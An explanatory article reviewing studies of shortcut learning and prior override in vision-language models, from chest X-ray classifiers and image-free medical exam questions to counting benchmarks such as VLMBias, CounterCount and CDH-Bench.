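A test at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even at hospitals they had not been trained on, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network that partly judges by sex will do better than chance at each. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative scans in the same way in both of the team's datasets. Some of the AUC of 0.76 in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts too. The team concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

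Zech and colleagues describe a hypothetical shortcut that testing at outside hospitals could miss entirely. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network could learn to look for the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and score well at every hospital that uses chest tubes. In an emergency department, it might then miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated and don't have a tube yet. Chest tubes do appear often in the NIH scans labeled as collapsed lungs.

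### Exam questions without the image

The networks described so far date from 2018 to 2023 and were built to read X-rays. General-purpose VLMs can answer medical questions about many kinds of image, and they have also learned a great deal about medicine from text. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether VLMs' scores on medical exam questions depend on the images. They used multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

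Without the images, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. Many questions describe the patient's symptoms in enough detail to suggest the answer, so such small drops are not necessarily a fault in the model. Clinicians who reviewed the JAMA questions judged that most could be answered from the text.

Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" and a list of five diseases. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing would give about 35 correct answers (20%), but GPT-5 got 66 without the image, too many to attribute to luck.

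Without the image, GPT-5 seems to rely on clues in the list of options. The team replaced the wrong options one by one with answers from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell with each replacement, reaching 20.0% when all four were new. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, since unrelated diseases are easy to rule out from the image. A model might recognise the original list from its training data, or it might infer which disease the other four were chosen to resemble. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Shuffling the original options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the image to 32.0%, so their order may also have helped a little.

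A good doctor would refuse to answer these questions without the image. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, often refused, which is why it scored only 3.4%. But the prompt required every model to reply with just an answer option, so the test is weak evidence of how often the other models would have pointed out the missing image without that restriction.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked AI models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported a normal result. If an upload fails without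 warning, a user could get a confident diagnosis of an image the model never received.

Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six image and video benchmarks when they received no images. Guessing accounts for part of this. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, where random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 70% with images would therefore keep about 71% of that score by guessing.

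In another experiment, they trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading VLM they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model must therefore have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions, so a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

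### Exam questions with a different image

A model that can guess the answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. To test this, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that supported a different option, and kept the text the same. GPT-5 chose the correct option 83.3% of the time with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. The table shows the results for five models, along with those for the 175 questions that require an image.

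| Model | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images. They acknowledge that the new images, which they found through a Google search and checked by hand, may be harder. Some may show the disease less clearly than the ones the journal chose. With only 40 questions, a few difficult images could account for a noticeable part of the drop. GPT-5 also did much better than chance with the new images, so it was using them at least some of the time.

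Two of the questions suggest that the errors have different causes. The original answer to one was dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer with no image, and again when a replacement image showed porphyria, another option. This looks like prior override. The original answer to the other question was a malformation at the base of the brain. When the replacement image showed a bulging blood vessel in the brain, all five models answered Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one, so they probably misread the image. The drop from 83.3% to 51.7% therefore does not measure how often GPT-5 stuck to the expected answer.

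### X-rays with misleading notes

In hospitals, a scan usually comes with text, such as the reason for the examination or an earlier report. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, August 2026) tested how this text affects ten VLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose developers have since released newer models. The models had to choose from 12 labels for each of 240 chest X-rays, first using the X-ray alone and then with added information that was either reliable or misleading.

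GPT-5.5 chose the right label 30.4% of the time when given only the X-ray. Its accuracy was 70.8% with a preliminary note based on the scan's real report, and 10.8% when a radiologist had rewritten the note to suggest a different finding. Across the ten models, an average of 78.1% of the answers that were right without the misleading note became wrong with it. Of these wrong answers, 85.3% matched the finding in the note.

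The wrong answer comes from the note and not from training, so this is not prior override in the strict sense. A model that reads fewer than one in three X-rays correctly has good reason to rely on a note over its own reading, and the prompt included no warning that the note might be wrong. In a small trial with GPT-5.5, a prompt that drew attention to possible conflicts reduced the number of overturned answers.

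Many of the correct answers were also unstable to begin with. An arrow pointing at the real abnormality, which should have helped, overturned 42.4% of them. Some were probably lucky guesses, since the weakest model was right only 8.3% of the time, the same rate as choosing randomly among 12 labels. But random instability can't explain why so many of the changed answers matched the note. By comparison, when a misleading arrow changed an answer, the new answer matched the finding the researchers meant to suggest only 16.5% of the time.

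### Written reports and covered evidence

VLMs can also write a full radiology report instead of choosing a label. Developers usually score these reports by comparing them with a radiologist's report, either by counting shared words or by checking whether both list the same findings. Most chest X-ray reports use similar phrases, so a model can score well on word overlap while barely using the scan. *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that score high on word overlap with repetitive, generic text that omits clinical terms.

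*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether each finding in a model's report depends on the part of the image that shows it. The benchmark uses two collections of chest X-rays in which boxes mark each abnormality. A model writes a report on the intact scan. The researchers then cover one or more of the boxed areas, have the model write another report, and compare the findings.

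The researchers count two kinds of failure. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after they have covered the evidence for it. For example, it might report fluid around the left lung when that area is hidden. In a contextual shortcut, the model stops reporting a finding that is still fully visible because they have covered a different abnormality that often occurs with it.

Ruffini and colleagues tested eight VLMs and found that shortcut use varied widely between models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports on intact scans were not necessarily the ones whose findings depended most on the right part of the image. The two scores can differ because a report on an intact scan gets credit for mentioning fluid whenever the patient has it, whether the model detected the fluid or inferred it from an enlarged heart. The second score distinguishes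 these cases because it is measured with the fluid hidden.

Some of these inferences are reasonable, since abnormalities do occur together and a radiologist who sees one has reason to look for the other. Covering part of a scan also makes it look unlike anything in the training data, which could change a model's report for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Direct shortcuts are the more serious failure because the model then reports something as an observation when it could not have observed it.

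### Errors in patient care

None of these studies links a shortcut to an error in a real patient's care. They used stored scans and exam questions, and no doctor acted on the answers. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quoted DeGrave as saying that clinical use of the COVID-19 detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. At least one detector that his team considered faulty, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research.

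## Counting legs and stripes in altered pictures

A model that misreads an X-ray may lack the skill to read it. Prior override is easier to recognise in altered pictures of familiar things, because most people can count a dog's legs at a glance. Two tests use such pictures. VLMBias is the source of the five-legged dogs and pumas, and CounterCount is newer and avoids large counts.

The most recent results come from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. With its thinking mode off, the model answered 96.9% of the questions about ordinary pictures correctly, but only 47.5% of those about altered ones.

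Models that reason before answering vary widely on VLMBias. In ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), the company's own Seed1.8 scored 62.0% at its highest thinking setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 30.2%, and GPT-5.1 21.7% at high reasoning effort. All four scored at least 91% on CountBench, an ordinary counting test. The VLMBias scores are only roughly comparable, because ByteDance Seed took some of them from other technical reports. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 24.3% in the model card but 16.0% in the original study. At least one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well on unusual counts as on normal ones in the multiple-choice part of another test, *CDH-Bench* (2026), which includes pictures of hands with extra fingers.

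### Seven kinds of altered picture

Vo and colleagues built VLMBias from seven kinds of picture, most of them with one familiar element added, removed or changed. Image generators made the animals and logos, and people discarded unclear results. Code drew the rest. Each picture appears at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

The questions are neutral. For animals they are "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", which don't mention the species or the expected number. Some earlier tests put a false statement in the question, such as asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows the opposite. A wrong answer to such a question might come from its wording rather than from what the model expects to see.

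Vo and colleagues first used 66 unaltered pictures to check that five models knew the subjects and their usual counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100%. On the altered pictures in the main test, they averaged 17.05%. Their bias rate, the share of the time they gave the usual answer, which was now wrong, was 75.7%.

| Pictures | What the researchers changed | Correct | Bias rate |
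|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, circles, points or curves | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and Chinese chess | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | True answer reversed in half of the pictures | 50.87% | 49.05% |
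| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The illusions inflate the average score. Half of these pictures are classic illusions in their original form, such as two equal circles that look unequal to people, and the models could often give the textbook answer. On the altered illusions alone they scored 23.74%, although the questions only required a yes or no. Using that figure instead of the 50.87% for all the illusions lowers the average over the seven kinds from 17.05% to about 13.2%.

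Each cell in the grids contains circles or tally marks, and their number follows a regular pattern except in one cell. Vo and colleagues invented the pattern, so a model can't know it from training. The "usual" answer is the number that would fit the neighbouring cells, so these errors are not prior override in the strict sense.

The wrong answers were also consistent. When Vo and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini each question five times, the most common answer made up about 93% of responses on average. When the models were asked afterwards how confident they were, their stated confidence averaged 91%.

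People make the same mistake when they see the picture very briefly. In a study with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds counted its legs correctly half the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, the figures were 94% and 5%. The trend is clear, although each viewing time had only 16 to 28 participants.

### When the counting itself is hard

A model can give the usual number without having ignored clear evidence. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and VLMBias includes boards with one more or one fewer. A model that cannot reliably tell 19 closely spaced lines from 20 does best to answer 19, for the same reason that "four" was the right answer when the evidence for a fifth leg was too weak. All five models scored 0% on the Go and Sudoku boards, but we can't tell from that score alone whether they could have counted the lines.

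Chessboards with 31 pieces and flags with 14 stripes have the same problem. Small details add to the difficulty. The models scored 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. In the grids, about a third of the answers matched neither the true count nor the surrounding pattern, so miscounting must be common there. The animals are the best evidence of prior override in VLMBias, since none has more than five legs to count.

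A model's total score can rise because it counts better in crowded pictures, with little change in how it handles familiar animals. GPT-5 scored 30.72% overall, about ten points more than o4-mini, the best of the original five models. More than half of that gain came from the chess pieces, where GPT-5 scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on the animals. ByteDance Seed gives only one overall VLMBias score for each model, so the 62.0% for Seed1.8 could reflect either better counting in crowded pictures or better handling of familiar animals.

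Even the animal errors may partly reflect weak counting. In a stronger version of their worked-example test, Vo and colleagues stressed that the labels were verified and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 then answered 60.81% of the questions correctly, up from 9.52% without any help. For o4-mini, the bias rate fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy reached only 8.30% because most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. GPT-4.1 could evidently count the legs in many of these pictures once it stopped relying on the usual number, whereas o4-mini mostly could not, or still did not count them.

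Models trained to point at objects did much better on animals. Moondream-2B, a very small VLM, returns the coordinates of each leg it finds, and the researchers used the length of that list as its answer. It scored 74.36%. The language model never has to produce the number itself, so it cannot write the expected one instead. However, the same model scored only 1.79% on game boards and 0% on the grids.

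Two other pointing models, both called Molmo, can answer with or without pointing. They pointed for 63% of the questions worded as "Count the legs" but only 39% of those worded as "How many legs". Their accuracy was 45.29% with the first wording and 29.49% with the second. The wording changed the accuracy of the five commercial models by only 1.2 percentage points.

### Removing the background and reasoning for longer

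Vo and colleagues suspected that the rest of the picture prompts the usual answer, so they removed it. They cropped the animal pictures to the legs, cut the logos out of the photographs, and redrew the flags and boards to look less familiar. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

The bias rate fell by almost twice as much as accuracy rose. Answers that were neither correct nor usual made up 7% of the total before the change and 27% after it. So the familiar surroundings caused many of the usual answers, but without them the models often miscounted. (The word "background" is a little misleading, since for the animals it included most of the body.)

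The researchers also compared accuracy with the length of written reasoning in o3, o4-mini and Grok-4. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. Very long reasoning apparently made the models less likely to give the usual answer but more likely to make other mistakes.

This is only a correlation. The models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them, in which case the drop at the end would not mean that extra reasoning does harm. Some models often skipped reasoning altogether; o3, for example, used no reasoning tokens for 36% of the questions.

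Tools that crop and enlarge pictures also helped little. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could use such tools, with the version that could not. Accuracy on the largest images rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%. The model used the tools for about 30% of the questions.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, removed that choice by supplying the crops and enlargements themselves. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. Without this help, GPT-5 averaged 78.3% on normal images and 46.7% on altered ones across five kinds of task, including counting. The prompts mention the usual fact before asking the question, which may have caused more errors than a neutral question would.

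### CounterCount and small numbers

CounterCount is meant to measure how much models rely on the prior while keeping the counting as easy as possible. It has 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a normal version and one in which an image generator changed the number of one kind of part, for example by giving a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels. The viewpoint, lighting and background stay the same. People checked every picture, and most of the counts are small. The pairs cover 379 subjects, from insects to currency symbols.

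In the main test, a model chooses among the true count, the usual count and two other numbers. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 14 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, all with thinking mode off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. When the models had to write the number themselves, the averages were 90.9% and 46.8%, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the gap.

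People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, which shows that the altered pictures are clear. These scores somewhat overstate how accurately a typical person would count, because each is based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, all of whom had passed a short counting test.

When the models answered incorrectly on altered pictures, they chose the usual count 77% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give about 33%. Ordinary miscounting could lead to the usual count somewhat more often than chance, because it is often close to the true count, but one of the other wrong options is usually just as close.

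Difficulty in counting also affects accuracy, which fell on altered pictures from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Insects and other crawling creatures, many of which have six or eight legs, were the hardest category at 20%. Housing, which included pictures such as a cottage with three chimneys, was the easiest at 82%. A second or third chimney would surprise few people, so the prior is probably weaker there too.

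Results on altered flags show how much the choice of alteration matters. The models tested in CounterCount averaged 78%, while those tested in VLMBias scored 9.25%. CounterCount includes a Japanese flag with two red circles, while VLMBias has flags with one extra stripe among a dozen. The models also differ, so the alterations may not explain the whole difference.

#### Missing parts and extra parts

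The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When the researchers removed parts, such as one of a cat's four legs, the bias rate was 64 to 67%, depending on how many they removed. When they added parts, it was 22 to 36%.

A plausible reason is that absence is weaker evidence than presence. A leg that isn't visible may be hidden behind another leg, while a visible third tail is probably really there. It is therefore reasonable to rely somewhat on prior knowledge when a part seems to be missing. But people who saw the same pictures were right almost every time, so the models relied on prior knowledge much more than the evidence justified.

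VLMBias altered its animals only by adding legs, and the models it tested gave the usual number for 94% of the animals. CounterCount often makes changes that are harder to miss than a fifth leg, such as giving a giraffe five heads, and most of the models it tested are newer.

#### Larger models

Model size had opposite effects in the two tests. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models relied more on the usual answer. Qwen2.5-VL had a bias rate of 52.56% with 7 billion weights and 67.94% with 72 billion. The researchers suggest that models with more knowledge also have stronger expectations. In CounterCount, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures in three of the four families tested at several sizes. The exception was Gemma-3, Google's older open family.

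A larger model may have both a stronger bias toward the usual count and better vision. Which matters more could depend on its training and on the pictures. Size did not determine the ranking across model families either. Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6% on the altered pictures and Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1%, both well ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.

### A warning, a blurred background and thinking mode

Alzahrani and colleagues tried three simple ways to make the models look more carefully. Each raised accuracy on the altered pictures by about 4 points, so most of the 42-point gap remained.

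They first added a warning that some images were digitally altered and an instruction to count only what was visible. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. People did about equally well with and without the warning. In VLMBias, accuracy also rose, by 1.9 points with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and by 2.7 points with a request to double-check the answer.

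Next, they kept the parts to be counted sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal. The average gains were the same as with the warning. Blurring can't hide the subject completely, because a model can still guess it from a sharp wing or paw. Blurring may also cause new errors by making it unclear whether all the visible legs belong to one animal.

Thinking mode raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the multiple-choice test and 4.6 points when the models wrote the number themselves. The team tested it on only four open models, two from Qwen3.5 and two from Gemma-4, with a single run each, so the result is weak evidence about the best commercial models. Their reasoning may be more effective, but most of the commercial models tested on the five-legged wolf still answered four at various reasoning settings.

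### Whether the models look at the right place

When a VLM writes its answer, attention weights determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one, including the tokens that represent the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much weight went to the image tokens covering the altered parts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, those tokens received 35.2% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it did not. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%.

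More attention need not be the cause of the correct answers. A conspicuous extra tail could both attract attention and be easy to count. The researchers therefore changed the attention directly. A model first calculates a score z for each token, and the token's attention weight is proportional to e^z. Adding log α to the score multiplies e^z by α:

e^(z + log α) = α × e^z

The model then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the four ears of a rabbit receive 10% of the attention and everything else receives 90%. With α = 3, the weight on the ears rises to 0.3 while the rest stays at 0.9, so the ears receive 25% of the attention after rescaling.

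Attention heads are the units that calculate these weights. The team applied this with α set to 2 or 3 in the 5 to 10% of heads that already focused most on the marked region. In some settings they also hid the rest of the picture from those heads. Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, by 3.3 points on average, and the bias rate fell by 4.0. The intervention adds no information to the picture, so the models must already have had some usable evidence that they were neglecting.

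The average gain is also an optimistic estimate, because Alzahrani and colleagues reported the best of 12 settings for each model and the method depends on someone having marked the parts to be counted. The gain is small even with these advantages, which suggests that attending to the wrong part of the picture is a small part of the problem, or that changing a few attention heads is too crude a way to correct it.

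### Words or recognition

The two teams disagree about where the prior comes from. Vo and colleagues argue that it comes largely from text. When they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture and asked the same questions, average accuracy fell by 4.49 points, with the largest drops in o4-mini (6.56 points) and o3 (6.41). They also point to the small VLM whose image encoder detected the fifth leg but whose answers omitted it, and conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

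Alzahrani and colleagues did the reverse, replacing the subject's name in CounterCount's standard question with a general word. "How many legs does this parrot have?" became "How many legs does this animal have?" Accuracy and bias hardly changed. They conclude that the model gives the usual count because it recognises the parrot in the picture, not because of the question's wording.

The two results are compatible. If a model can recognize a parrot from the picture, the word "parrot" adds no information, so removing it should make little difference. VLMBias supports this, because its questions never named the animals and the bias rate was still 94%. Words are evidently not needed to trigger the prior, but they may strengthen it when the picture leaves some doubt. For instance, a model may be less likely to match an altered illusion to the textbook version without the caption "Ebbinghaus illusion".

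It is unclear how much of the 4.49-point drop is due to the name. Any text above a picture might distract a model, and Vo and colleagues did not include a caption with unrelated words for comparison.

The trigger for the prior is also separate from where the model stores it. A model could recognise the parrot from its shape and then retrieve "two legs" from knowledge learned from text. The test that replaces "parrot" with "animal" shows that the name is not needed as a trigger, but not whether the knowledge came from text or pictures.

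Hiding the subject raised accuracy by 21 points in VLMBias but by only 4 in CounterCount. The wording of the questions may be one reason. When Vo and colleagues cropped a picture to the legs, their question referred only to "this animal". CounterCount's standard question would have named the blurred parrot, so the model could have identified it from the name. The models and the methods of hiding also differed, so researchers would need to test this explanation directly, for example by blurring the parrot and replacing its name with "animal" in the same question. If accuracy then rose by much more than 4 points, either the picture or the name would be enough to trigger the prior.

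## Pictures that contradict common sense

*CDH-Bench*, released in March 2026, tests VLMs on pictures that contradict common sense. It has 300 pairs of generated pictures, each with an altered picture and a normal one that closely matches it in composition, background and style. The altered picture shows an odd count in 100 pairs, such as a chicken with six wings, an odd attribute in another 100, such as a blue banana, and an odd relation in the last 100, such as mice hunting cats.

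The researchers ask a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question about every picture. For the chicken, the yes/no question is "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" and the multiple-choice question is "How many wings does this chicken have?", with the options 2, 4, 6 and 8. They ask the same questions about both pictures in a pair, but show the model only one picture at a time. The four options always include the right answer for each picture in the pair, so the usual answer is always among them.

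### How CDH-Bench measures the failure

The benchmark has three measures besides plain accuracy:

- accuracy drop = accuracy on normal pictures − accuracy on altered pictures
- relative drop = accuracy drop ÷ accuracy on normal pictures
- collapse rate = errors that match the usual answer ÷ all errors (altered pictures, multiple choice only)

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 94.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly for normal pictures and 58.9% for altered ones. Its accuracy fell by 35.8 points, a relative drop of 37.8%. Of its 123 errors on the altered pictures, 90 matched the usual answer, a collapse rate of 73.2%. Random errors would match it about 33% of the time.

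The collapse rate leaves out correct answers, unlike the bias rate. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 both gave the usual answer for about 30% of the altered pictures. Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors but has a higher collapse rate than GPT-5.4 (85.8%).

| Model | Yes/no, normal | Yes/no, altered | Multiple choice, normal | Multiple choice, altered | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 81.7% | 58.2% |
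| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.0% | 75.9% | 95.6% | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.3% | 83.7% | 94.3% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 72.0% | 87.3% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Seed1.8 | 91.7% | 76.7% | 91.7% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.3% | 75.7% | 94.0% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 63.7% | 94.7% | 58.9% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.3% | 64.0% | 94.3% | 53.3% | 78.6% |
| Average | 91.6% | 75.2% | 92.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

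Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the table doesn't show how well the best current ones do.

The researchers argue that if a model gets the normal picture right and the altered version wrong, the best explanation is that its prior overrode the evidence. But a model that always gave the usual answer would score 100% on the normal pictures, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that a model can detect the detail in question.

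Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, replaced normal pictures with random noise and found that eight VLMs still averaged over 95% on one type of question, so a model can do well on such questions without using the picture. Their benchmark, ContraSense, consists of generated scenes such as a boat in a bathroom or a burning ice cube. The best model they tested, the older GPT-4.1, scored 60.0% on these scenes and 86.1% on normal ones. People scored 96.0% on the odd scenes. The scoring is strict, because a picture counts as correct only if the model answers all six questions about it correctly. A model that got 92% of individual questions right, with its errors spread at random, would score about 61%.

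### Yes/no and multiple-choice questions

In CDH-Bench, average accuracy on altered pictures was 8.3 points lower with multiple-choice questions than with yes/no questions. The researchers attribute this to competition between the answers. A multiple-choice question offers both "6 wings" and "2 wings" as answers, and the model's prior favours the second. The yes/no question also mentions both numbers, but the model only has to answer yes or no.

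Guessing may explain the difference just as well. A blind guess is right half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time with four options. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest:

yes/no accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

multiple-choice accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 75.2% on yes/no questions then gives a k of about 50%, and 66.9% on multiple choice gives about 56%. By this estimate, the models answered slightly more questions without guessing in the multiple-choice format. The estimate is crude, since models that miss the evidence tend to give the usual answer instead of guessing at random. Kimi K2.5's results on odd counts fit the competition account better, because its accuracy fell from 76% to 47%, more than the loss of lucky guesses can explain. Researchers could settle the matter by asking the same multiple-choice questions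 with the usual answer replaced by another wrong one.

In the yes/no format, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.7 points more accurate on the altered pictures than on the normal ones. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a tendency to answer "no" rather than greater skill with odd pictures. In the published examples, the correct answer is "yes" for the normal picture and "no" for the altered one, so such a tendency would raise accuracy on altered pictures and lower it on normal ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the lowest yes/no accuracy on normal pictures of all eight models, which fits this explanation.

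It was still the best model on altered pictures. If its accuracy on normal pictures had matched the average of 91.6%, its drop would have been 1.3 points, still the smallest in the group. On multiple-choice questions, where it couldn't benefit from a preference for "no", its drop was 7.3 points, again the smallest.

### Questions that a picture cannot answer

Some of the benchmark's questions are flawed. One pair shows a person holding up both hands, with a sixth finger on one hand in the altered version. The multiple-choice question for both pictures is "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" For the normal picture, the right answer is "Both hands have 5 fingers", which isn't unusual.

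The researchers published the replies of five Qwen3-VL models to this pair. All five got the normal hands right with the yes/no question, but four got them wrong with the multiple-choice question. When given options, only the model with 32 billion weights found the sixth finger in the altered picture. It chose the same option for the normal hands, so its one correct answer may have come from the hint in the question. Such a hint makes altered pictures easier and normal ones harder, which shrinks the measured drop. This wording may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did about equally well on odd and normal counts with multiple choice, got only 80% of the normal ones right.

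Another question is about the density of a piece of foam, with options that include "Dense and heavy" and "Light and airy". A photograph can't show how heavy foam is. A model that answers "Light and airy" for both pictures is relying on its prior, but it isn't ignoring clear evidence, because the pictures contain none. Other attribute pictures contradict common sense about temperature, which a photograph can only suggest, with steam or frost.

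These questions probably inflate the failure rate for attributes. Averaged over the eight models, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 28.8 points for attributes, 26.4 for counts and 21.9 for relations. When the models were wrong, they gave the usual answer 88% of the time on attributes, 76% on relations and 63% on counts. The researchers single out counting as the most persistent weakness, and accuracy on altered pictures was lowest for counting (62%). But in more than a third of the counting errors, the model picked a number that was neither the true one nor the usual one.

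### Size and thinking in one model family

To separate the effects of size and reasoning, the researchers compared models from the Qwen3-VL family, which comes in two separately trained versions: Instruct, which answers directly, and Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first. The table shows accuracy on altered pictures, averaged over the two question formats.

| Number of weights | Instruct | Thinking |
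|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 36.2% | 53.2% |
| 4 billion | 43.2% | 51.2% |
| 8 billion | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| 32 billion | 50.8% | 58.4% |

The smallest Thinking model beat the largest Instruct model. Some of its advantage over the smallest Instruct model comes from better general ability, since thinking also raised multiple-choice accuracy on normal pictures from 74% to 93% at that size. The larger models already scored near 90% or above on normal pictures without thinking, so their gains on altered pictures are better evidence that thinking helps with those pictures in particular.

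Higher accuracy need not mean less reliance on the prior. With multiple choice, the 8-billion Instruct model made 174 errors on altered pictures, of which 137 matched the usual answer. The Thinking model made 150 errors, of which 134 matched it. Thinking mostly reduced other errors, so the collapse rate, the share of errors that match the usual answer, rose from 79% to 89%. Thinking had a larger effect at 32 billion weights, where the bias rate fell from about 46% to 33%.

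The written reasoning on the six-fingered hand suggests why thinking can fail. When asked the yes/no question, all five Thinking models answered that both hands had five fingers. Their reasoning included a count, but most just stated a number for each hand. One listed the thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky, which left no place for a sixth finger.

### Measuring the prior without a picture

CDH-Bench's designers decided which answer counts as the usual one. In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026), Chen, Hu and Luo, who also worked on CDH-Bench, instead measured each model's own preference by having two open models score the answer options without a picture. In most categories, when a model got an altered picture wrong, it tended to choose the option it had preferred without a picture. This is more direct evidence of prior override than the collapse rate.

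It also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract the preference:

corrected score = score with picture − λ × score without picture

Each score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an option, shifted so that the scores for a question average zero. The correction subtracts λ times an option's score without the picture from its score with the picture. Suppose a picture shows a dog with two heads and the options are "one" and "two". With the picture, the model scores "one" at 0.2 and "two" at −0.2, so it answers "one". Without the picture, the scores are 1 and −1. With λ = 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for "one" and −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for "two", so the answer changes to "two".

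For a clear picture of a normal dog, the answer "one" might score 1.5. The correction lowers that to 1, which is still high enough to keep the answer. If the picture were blurred and the score only 0.3, the same correction would make the model answer wrongly. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a simple formula to choose λ for each question, and they change an answer only when the corrected scores clearly support another.

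On 230 pairs of pictures with multiple-choice questions, the method corrected 21 of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers on altered pictures and made 3 correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy by 7.8 points. Accuracy on normal pictures rose by 0.4 points. For LLaVA-1.6-34B, an older model, accuracy rose by 7.0 points on altered pictures and fell by 0.4 points on normal ones. Most errors probably remain, because Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct got more than half of the altered pictures wrong in the original multiple-choice test. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't correct free-text answers.

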